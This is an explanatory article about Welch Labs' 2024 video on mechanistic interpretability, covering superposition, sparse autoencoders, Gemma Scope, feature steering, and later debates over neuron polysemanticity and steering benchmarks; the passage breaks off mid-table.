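# "The Dark Matter of AI": the Welch Labs video on mechanistic interpretability

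## The video, its maker and its audience

Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) is an animated YouTube video about how researchers try to find out what happens inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Stephen Welch, an engineer who runs the Welch Labs channel, published it on 23 December 2024. Its examples come largely from Gemma, a family of language models that Google lets anyone download, and from research at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The video lasts 24 minutes and 9 seconds, according to a copy of the channel's video list stored with Welch Labs' *How DeepSeek Rewrote the Transformer [MLA]*.

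Developers train language models rather than writing their rules by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, but it doesn't show how the network does so. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it as a bottom-up form of reverse engineering: researchers start from small components and their connections, and look for the precise computations that turn an input into an output. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, popularized the approach. The video's title comes from his comparison of dark matter with the concepts that researchers think a model contains but have not yet extracted.

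### How a language model gets from text to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed during training. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a free set of interpretability tools for Gemma, includes an illustration with a sentence about a storm in which it was "raining cats & dogs all night". The initial vector for "dogs" in that sentence is the same as it would be in an article about kennels. The layers that follow have to add the information that the word is part of an idiom about rain.

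The Gemma model in the video has 26 layers, each containing two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that "raining" can affect the vector at "dogs". The second block, a multi-layer perceptron, then processes each position separately using neurons. In the simplest version, a neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function that keeps the output at or near zero unless the total is high enough. Each neuron outputs a single number. Researchers use "activation" for a whole list of such numbers, which the network computes at one point while processing an input.

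Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update, which the network adds to what was already there. If h is the vector at one token, and leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer does this:

h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + perceptron(h′)

(The attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier tokens.) This running vector is called the residual stream. After 26 layers, it is the sum of the original token vector and 52 updates. The network converts this sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Researchers can easily read the stream between any two layers, or add something to it and see how the later layers respond.

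The list of numbers is hard to read. To answer a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for example, a model might use concepts such as Shakespeare, literature and nature, according to Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes explanations of machine learning. A single place in the list can respond to many different concepts, instead of each concept having its own place. Much of the second half of the video deals with this problem.

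Welch also covers instruction tuning, the step that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Developers then train it further on examples of requests with good answers. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the developers train the model towards the kind that people preferred. Many researchers use "instruction tuning" only for the training on examples, but the outline of the video uses it for both. Tuning keeps the 26 layers and the residual stream and changes only the numbers inside them. Developers can't tell from good behaviour after tuning what has changed in the computation.

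### The running order

The fullest written outline of the Welch Labs video is a set of eight third-party notes, each with a heading, a short description and a timestamp. The timestamps cannot be right, because the last is at 9:05, which would leave the remaining fifteen minutes of the video without notes.

A later video on the same channel makes it possible to correct these times. The same site's notes on Welch Labs' *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025) list linear probes (simple read-outs that researchers fit to a network's activations) at 6:26 and the closing topic at 13:31. The official chapter list in that video's description has them at 15:13 and 32:24. In both cases, the site's time is about 0.42 times the official one. The times in the right-hand column below are estimates because they depend on the same ratio holding for the 2024 video.

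| Topic | Mark in the notes | Probable place in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter analogy | 1:26 | about 3½ minutes |
| Residual stream | 2:12 | about 5 minutes |
| Instruction tuning | 2:36 | about 6 minutes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3:04 | about 7½ minutes |
| Neurons with several meanings | 6:10 | about 14½ minutes |
| Superposition | 6:28 | about 15½ minutes |
| Sparse autoencoders | 6:56 | about 16½ minutes |
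| Steering | 9:05 | about 21½ minutes |

By this estimate, the notes reach almost to the end of the video, but with gaps. About seven minutes pass between the introduction of mechanistic interpretability and the first note on neurons with several meanings, and about five more between sparse autoencoders and steering. The wording is also unreliable, and the notes on the 2025 video give the researcher Neel Nanda's name as "Neil Nandanda". The notes are good evidence of which topics Welch covers and in what order, but they do not reproduce his narration and cannot be used to quote him or describe particular scenes.

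The video is ordered like a story. Welch first presents the mystery through Olah's analogy, then explains how the model works. The research methods come after the halfway point, once viewers know what they are for.

### Stephen Welch

In 2012 Welch and a friend started a company that used neural networks to build a tool for guitar players, he recalled in the 2019 SuperDataScience podcast interview *Building Machine Autonomy With Neural Networks*. Textbooks and software were scarce, so learning the subject took him a whole summer, and he wrote his own small library in the programming language Python. To spare other people the trouble, he then decided to make videos in the style of MinutePhysics, a popular channel of short physics animations. The first had a thousand views the morning after he released it.

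His day job was vice president of machine learning at Autonomous Fusion, a self-driving startup in Atlanta, and then vice president of data science at Mariner, which builds deep-learning systems that spot defects in factories. He also taught a graduate class in machine learning and computer vision at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, according to SuperDataScience's *Big Global Problems Worth Solving with Machine Learning* (2021).

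The channel was a sideline for about ten years. Welch went full time in 2024, the year of the dark matter video, as he told the mathematics site The Aperiodical in June 2025 for its *-e^iπ to Watch* feature. He had lost his love of mathematics and science at college and blamed the teaching, which he called a "dry technical husk" of the real thing, a phrase he borrowed from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. He makes his videos for "enthusiastic high schoolers, college students", and anyone else interested who has some technical background. He aims to make one video a month, each around 20 minutes long. The videos combine overhead shots of his hands drawing on paper with computer animation, much of it made with manim, a programming library for mathematical animation.

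He could take some knowledge for granted in December 2024 because his earlier videos had covered it. They include a seven-part series on how neural networks learn, a fifteen-part series on machine learning and vision, and *The moment we stopped understanding AI*, which is about AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern boom in deep learning. Regular viewers would have met neurons and layers many times before, while newcomers get a much faster introduction.

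Welch told SuperDataScience that people respond to a good story in the same way, however technical the subject. He told The Aperiodical that he starts from the most compelling question he can find. This approach gives him a reason to dwell on what nobody understands, which is relevant when interpreting a title like *The Dark Matter of AI*.

### Reception

There is very little record of how people received the video. The stored copy of the channel's video list gives lengths but no view counts, so there is no dated figure for its audience. There is also no published comment from interpretability researchers and no substantial forum discussion.

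A few resource lists point to the video or its channel. Optimal Access, a site for collections of links, has an entry for the video dated 5 June 2025. Its page on mechanistic interpretability has only two other items, a talk by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, and an interview clip with Chris Olah. Being listed with them is a compliment to the video, but a place in such a short collection is weak evidence of influence. *Detailed Explainers (Videos)*, a personal list of machine-learning videos, recommends the Welch Labs channel as a whole, along with the channels 3Blue1Brown and Jia-Bin Huang.

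The clearest case of a course choosing a video on this subject is a unit called "Understanding AI" from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Its section *How does AI think?* has 35 minutes of core material, starting with the video *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?*, and does not include the Welch Labs video. Several of the other items are sceptical of the field, including *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* and, as optional reading, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. BlueDot does not explain its selection there, but the Welch Labs video runs 24 minutes and would take up most of the core time, which is an obvious reason to leave it out whatever its quality.

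Welch did not single out the video either when The Aperiodical asked him for highlights six months after its release. He named his most successful video, which was an old one on imaginary numbers, and two recent ones that he thought had come out well. Those two were about Euler's formula and neural scaling, the way a model's error falls as developers add data and computing power.

There is better evidence of classroom use for the imaginary numbers series. Its first episode had about three million views by 2019, and Welch said then that he had spoken to many teachers who used the series in high schools. Two years later his podcast host said the whole channel had more than 300,000 subscribers and 20 million views. Welch therefore had a large audience well before the dark matter video, but no one has published a test of what viewers knew before and after watching it, so how much they learned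 is unknown.

### The 2025 video on grokking

Welch returned to interpretability a year later with *The most complex model we actually understand*, released in December 2025 (on the 23rd according to the Welch Labs description, the 20th according to third-party notes). It is about grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to get new ones right. A team at OpenAI came across the effect in 2021, reportedly because a researcher left a model training over a vacation. Welch noted that he could not reach the team to confirm the story.

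The network in question does one small job. It receives two whole numbers x and y, and has to return the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Nanda and colleagues worked out how it does this, and the answer resembles a clock. The network represents each number as an angle, using sines and cosines. At one of the frequencies it uses, every step of one turns the hand by 4/113 of a full circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a hand that passes the top of the dial starts again by itself, just as the remainder does. To add angles when it has only their sines and cosines, the network relies on an identity from school trigonometry:

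cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b)

The researchers also found that the improvement is less sudden than it looks. They removed the important frequencies from the network's output during training and measured how much worse it did on examples it had already seen. The damage grew well before the network's answers to new examples improved. So the clock was already forming while the usual scores showed only memorization. A final clean-up phase then removed what the network had memorized.

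Welch did some of the research himself. The identity needs products, such as cos(a) times cos(b), and it is not obvious which part of the network computes them. Nanda and colleagues had suggested the neurons of the perceptron block, but Welch reports in his technical notes that he found more evidence for the attention block. He published his code. He also discussed the work with Nanda, and spoke to Emmanuel Ameisen and Wes Gurnee about their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

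That study is the source of the video's only example from a full-size language model. To place line breaks, Haiku tracks how many characters the current line contains. The Welch Labs notes describe this count as a curved shape in six dimensions, which the attention blocks rotate to compare distances. Researchers can account for nearly all of the addition network's computation, but the Haiku study explains only how the model handles line breaks.

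## Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers can study a network one neuron at a time by collecting the inputs that produce each neuron's highest outputs and looking for what those inputs have in common. Sometimes the answer is clear, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Anthropic researchers found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher can't tell from a high output alone which of the four the model is processing.

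This is the first research problem in the Welch Labs video. The explanation it gives is superposition, a hypothesis that a team at Anthropic published in 2022. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. (A feature is a concept that the model represents internally.)

### The superposition hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) assumes that each feature is a direction in activation space. A model with a Shakespeare direction, for example, represents "more Shakespeare" by adding more of that vector. A later layer can read the feature back by taking the dot product of the activation and the direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results.

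When two directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero and neither affects the reading of the other. But a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, and a language model has many more concepts than that to represent. More directions fit if they don't have to be at right angles, but this causes interference, because an active feature then produces false readings for other features whose directions aren't at right angles to its own.

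The amount of interference depends on how often features are active together. Most text has nothing to do with Shakespeare, and most text about Shakespeare has nothing to do with tax law. Features that are rarely active seldom interfere with each other. A cut-off at zero, like the one in a simple neuron, can also remove negative false readings.

Three features in a plane are enough to see this. Call them A, B and C, and give them vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

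A = (1, 0)

B = (−1/2, √3/2)

C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of the vectors A, B and C have a dot product of −1/2. The model stores the sum of the vectors for the active features, and a later layer takes the dot product of that sum with each vector.

| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After a cut-off at zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
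| A, B and C | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the cut-off restores the right answer exactly. When two are active, the model still identifies the right pair but gives each feature half its true value. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the information is lost.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features are active. Suppose each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The average squared error is then about 0.004. Giving A and B a dimension each and leaving C out would raise the error to 0.05, more than ten times as high. If each feature is active on half of inputs, the error is about 0.56 with overlapping and 0.5 with C left out, so overlapping is worse.

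Elhage and colleagues let a small network find its own arrangement. In the simplest experiment it received five made-up features, some more important than others, and had to squeeze them through two dimensions and rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of five feature values and h is the two-number summary. The columns of W are the directions that training assigns to the features, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalized errors on important features more heavily.

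The researchers then varied sparsity, which is how often a feature is zero. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger toy networks produced triangles and tetrahedra, and features entered superposition abruptly, as in a phase change in physics. Some networks could also compute with overlapping features, for example by taking absolute values.

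Polysemantic neurons follow from this picture. If the two coordinates in the triangle example are the outputs of two neurons, the first neuron's output goes up for A and down for both B and C, while the second's goes up for B and down for C. Neither neuron has a single meaning, although all three features are well defined.

A polysemantic neuron does not prove that the network has run out of room for its features. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* points out that neurons can have several meanings without any superposition. Two features at right angles fit into two neurons, but if their directions run diagonally, each neuron responds to both. The toy experiment by Elhage and colleagues shows that superposition can happen in a trained network, but they chose the features and their sparsity in advance, so it does not settle whether it happens in real models. They acknowledged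 that it was unclear how the result would carry over to full-size models.

### The contrast with vision models

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in a vision model, Google's image-recognition network InceptionV1. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the third-party notes on the Welch Labs video, neurons in vision models "cleanly detect faces or cars", unlike those in language models, but this is not true in general.

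*Zoom In* contains clean examples, including a car detector that combines neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. In the next layer, however, the car feature appeared to spread across a set of neurons that mostly detected dogs. *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition, so the hypothesis originated in work on a vision model.

The notes also contain a milder version of the claim, that language models are polysemantic more often than vision models. The 2023 interpretability results for language models were low. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. A project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But he also says that almost none of the neurons in the last layer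 of InceptionV1, a vision model, were easy to interpret. Clean neurons were common in some of its other layers. These results come from different measures, so they don't show which kind of model is more polysemantic.

### Cammarata's challenge

Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, published his essay on 15 October 2026. It is nearly 26,000 words long, and he labels it a working hypothesis. He claims that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition, including the evidence in *Zoom In*.

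If the network had encoded its car feature in dog neurons, something in a later layer should detect that particular combination and recover the car feature. Cammarata reports that nothing does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. He also thinks the cat and car neuron simply responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026).

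Cammarata blames the messy last layer of InceptionV1 on the network's design and on weak interpretability tools. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This is his most useful experiment because it tests whether a shortage of neurons causes superposition. If it does, a smaller network should contain more arbitrary mixtures. He found broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for specific cars.

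His evidence for language models is more tentative. In recent models, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so he counts the two signs separately and calls each one a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

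He thinks most of what still looks polysemantic is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron responds to one narrow pattern early in training and later to related ones as well. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that it combined two unrelated things.

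Even if "iy" and "do it yourself" count as two meanings, Cammarata argues that the reason they share a neuron matters more than the count. Under superposition, the combination is almost arbitrary, so knowing one meaning gives almost no clue to the others. If the meanings instead come from recursive generalization, a researcher can follow the links between them and study the network directly, without first training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle it. Much current research assumes that this untangling is necessary. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, July 2025) still treated the side effects of superposition as a central obstacle to explaining a model as a whole, beyond its behaviour on single examples.

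Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on the layer's depth, on what counts as "one thing" (similar idioms in two languages could count as one or two), and especially on how many of the weaker activations a researcher considers. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds most strongly to the ship and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates from relatively small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He gave an overall number only because early readers felt lost without one.

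His tools also made mistakes in the other direction. One looked only at the preceding text, so it reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

### The replies

Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that the first reactions included praise from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from a researcher at the company who called the essay a "major moment in scientific history".

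Other researchers were much less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Hilton's objection would stand even if the 90% figure were exact, because researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still be far from knowing what billions of connections between them compute. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

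More detailed evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a Goodfire paper that Cammarata co-authored. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called "experts". Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that far outweighed the rest. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, which a second model used to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random text rather than text that nearly fit the description.

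Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that calling a neuron polysemantic depends on what counts as a single concept. They therefore sort a neuron's activity by what it does in the network, and treat similarity of meaning as secondary.

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs can still have a consistent effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 that fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about who wrote the Gospel of John. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once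 about 1% of the time or less. This is the best support for Cammarata from outside Goodfire, but it concerns what a neuron contributes to the output, so it is compatible with the old observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs.

Another difficulty is the choice of text. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which documents Goodfire had used and suggested trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. Researchers want interpretability partly to predict how models will behave in unfamiliar situations. An average over ordinary text gives those situations hardly any weight, so a 2.9% rise in error could hide a large failure on rare inputs.

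Scale further complicates the sparsity result. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could explain a prediction by reading 286,000 labels. The post does not test whether the labels would be clear. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure, which for now rests on Goodfire's own preliminary audits.

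## Finding features in Gemma and Claude, and steering with them

If single neurons mix several meanings, researchers need another unit to study. The Welch Labs video uses the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the language model's activations. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation by combining a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction that ideally stands for one concept. In feature steering, researchers turn a concept up or down while the model runs and see how its answers change.

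### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation. In the notation of Google DeepMind's technical paper on Gemma Scope, the autoencoder does this:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns x into f, a list of feature strengths that is much longer than x itself. The function σ sets low values to zero, so most of the list is zero for any one token. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, the rebuilt activation. The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of W_dec. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make this quantity as small as possible:

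loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. With this term alone, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. The penalty increases the loss when entries are active, and researchers set its strength by choosing λ.

This reduces accuracy. In the earlier designs, the penalty is the sum of the strengths. Suppose that x = 2d₁ and λ = 0.4. If only feature 1 is used, at strength f₁, the squared error plus the weighted penalty is (2 − f₁)² + 0.4f₁. This total is lowest at f₁ = 1.8, although the true strength is 2. Researchers call this underestimate shrinkage. Gemma Scope's penalty instead counts the active features, whatever their strength. The best value is then exactly 2, but leaving out a feature weaker than about 0.63 gives a lower total than including it. A higher λ gives shorter lists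 that are easier to read, but leaves out more of the weak features.

The choice of σ matters for a similar reason. The earlier designs use ReLU, the same cut-off at zero as in the toy models. Suppose overlap between directions gives an inactive feature a false reading of 0.2. ReLU can remove it only with an offset of −0.2, which also lowers a correct reading of 1 to 0.8. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature. It sets readings below the threshold to zero and leaves readings above it unchanged, so a threshold of 0.3 removes the false reading and keeps the correct one at 1.

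The three vectors from the superposition example show the whole process. The directions of A, B and C are d₁, d₂ and d₃, all offsets are zero, and the activation function is ReLU. The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction.

| Activation x | Dot products | Feature strengths f | Rebuilt activation x̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | 2d₁ |
| d₁ + d₂ | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂ |

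The autoencoder rebuilds the first activation exactly. For the second, it again finds the right pair, but at half strength, so it rebuilds the activation at half its length. The missing part is also half as long as the activation, so 25% of the squared length is unexplained.

The decoder could have rebuilt d₁ + d₂ exactly from the strengths (1, 1, 0). The encoder misses them because it computes every strength in a single step and never corrects for the overlap. Slower methods search for the best list of strengths. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried several but preferred the simple encoder because it could handle billions of activations, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access.

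Training produces a numbered list of features without names. Usually another language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short label. Researchers can then have a model rate how well the label fits other passages.

### From a one-layer model to Claude

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train a language model in which each neuron had only one meaning. They made superposition impossible by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings.

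They explained the failure with a model that has one on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that word perfectly and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always has to guess between two words, and the average error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

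So they left the language model as it was and trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activations. The model had one layer with 512 neurons. The smallest autoencoder had 512 features and the largest had 131,072, but they did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. They found that more training data made features sharper and easier to interpret. They also had to keep resetting features that had stopped firing.

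It was unclear whether this would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the network, where they expected to find abstract concepts, and trained three autoencoders on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

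About 65% of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 35% of the 4 million in the middle one. That leaves roughly 12 million active features in the largest and 2.7 million in the middle one, so an eightfold increase in size produced a little over four times as many. Some of the inactive features may represent very rare concepts, but the researchers treated them as dead and expected better training to reduce their number.

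One of the features fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To check the labels of four features, Templeton and colleagues asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each feature fitted its label. Strong activations fitted well, but weak ones fitted less well. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings aren't representative of features in general.

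*Scaling Monosemanticity* also lists shrinkage among the method's weaknesses. A more basic problem is that the loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, while researchers want features that people can understand, and nobody can directly measure how understandable a feature is.

OpenAI worked at a similar scale. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They enforced sparsity differently, by keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries for each token and setting the rest to zero.

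### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

Neither company released the weights of these models, so outsiders could read about the features but not experiment with them. In July 2024, Gemma Scope made such experiments possible on the Gemma 2 models. Its main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The main 400 have over 30 million features, though Google DeepMind expects many to overlap. The autoencoders cover every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, at three places per layer, and a few layers of the largest.

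Few outside groups could have paid for this. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). Using the results takes much less computing power. Anyone with a suitable computer can download Gemma and an autoencoder, read the feature strengths for a sentence, and change them. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* points out that people who don't write code can explore the features on the website Neuronpedia. The site also has a steering tool.

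The video's Gemma model has 26 layers, and the only Gemma 2 model with that number is the smallest, Gemma 2 2B. Viewers can therefore look up the same model's features on Neuronpedia. Feature 5970 in an autoencoder for layer 18 concerns dark matter, and Neuronpedia shows three labels for it, all written by language models. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to Dark Matter in various contexts", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "Dark Matter". Gemini 2.0 Flash described it more broadly, as words that come before "Matter", "Voice", "End" and several others.

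The broader label is probably more accurate. The feature is active on 2.6% of tokens, and ordinary text doesn't mention dark matter that often. About 74 of this autoencoder's 16,384 features are active on a given token, so the average feature is active on 0.45% of tokens. The astronomical labels may fit the strongest activations, but they can't describe most of the others. The tokens the feature promotes most are also mixed. "PhysRevLett", from the name of a physics journal, makes sense, but "Hemisphere", "WebControls" and "Emeritus" have no obvious connection with dark matter. A viewer who searches the site for a concept and opens the first match could easily mistake the label for an established fact.

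### Steering

To steer with feature 1, researchers encode x, replace the strength f₁ with a chosen value c, and decode the new list. They then add back the part of x that the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out these steps in full. Everything except the change to feature 1 cancels, which leaves:

x′ = x + (c − f₁)d₁

The later layers continue from x′ instead of x. A high c strengthens the concept, a c of zero removes it, and a negative c pushes the model away from it. Researchers often call this clamping because they hold the feature at c on every token.

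The three-vector example also shows a side effect of steering. Suppose x = d₁ + d₂, where the strengths were (0.5, 0.5, 0), and we set feature 1 to 5. The new activation is x + 4.5d₁, and the encoder outputs (5, 0, 0). Feature 2 drops from 0.5 to 0 because its direction overlaps with d₁. In a real model, two directions usually overlap much less, but a large enough push can still disturb other features.

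When Anthropic's researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude described itself as the bridge. In May 2024 the company put a steered version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives examples of the model's answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The company emphasized that it had not told the model to play a part or trained it further.

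*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a more informative experiment with a feature that fires on mistakes in Python, C and Scheme code, including division by zero and misspelled variable names, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped the feature at three times its maximum activation, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they clamped it at a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. In one case it rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

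These experiments are good evidence that the features affect the model's behaviour. The researchers labelled each feature from text in which it was active, then switched it on where it was inactive, and the effects matched the labels. But setting a feature to several times its observed maximum puts the network in a state it doesn't reach by itself, so the result may not show what the feature does at ordinary strength. The researchers used steering to test whether features have the expected effects, and did not rigorously compare their method with other ways of steering.

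The notes on the Welch Labs video record clamping demonstrations with both Claude and Gemma. They don't name the Gemma feature or the prompt.

### AxBench and the replies

A month after the video, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provided the missing comparison. It tested a dozen ways of steering the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers of each, using 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features. Each method had to bring a concept into the model's answers to ten everyday instructions. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 settings, chose the best on half of the instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

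A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. An answer that talks only about a bridge and ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

Prompting, which means telling the model to include the concept, averaged 0.894. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165. LoRA, a form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights, reached 0.615. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns a single direction from examples and reached 0.543. Difference-in-means also did better than the autoencoders, with 0.239. It subtracts the average activation over 72 examples without the concept from the average over 72 examples with it. Some other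 simple methods did worse than the autoencoders, including a linear probe at 0.098.

The result weakens the case for using autoencoders to control models more than it weakens the claim that features have effects. Wu and colleagues also accepted that poor labels were partly responsible. Neuronpedia's labels often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas, and a method can't do well if its feature is mislabeled.

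They tried to solve this by using labelled examples to find the feature that best detected each concept. The average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but steering got slightly worse, at 0.157. So a feature that reliably responds to a concept may do little to make the model write about it.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) built their reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, on this difference. They gave each feature an output score. They list the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers, and few of them also responded consistently to the same words in the input. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fired on the word "primary".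 Steering with it did nothing at low strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Steering with a "hair" feature in layer 22 produced a normal sentence about a girl's messy hair.

The researchers then reran the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, without the features that had low output scores.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 | Wu and colleagues |
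| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 | Wu and colleagues |
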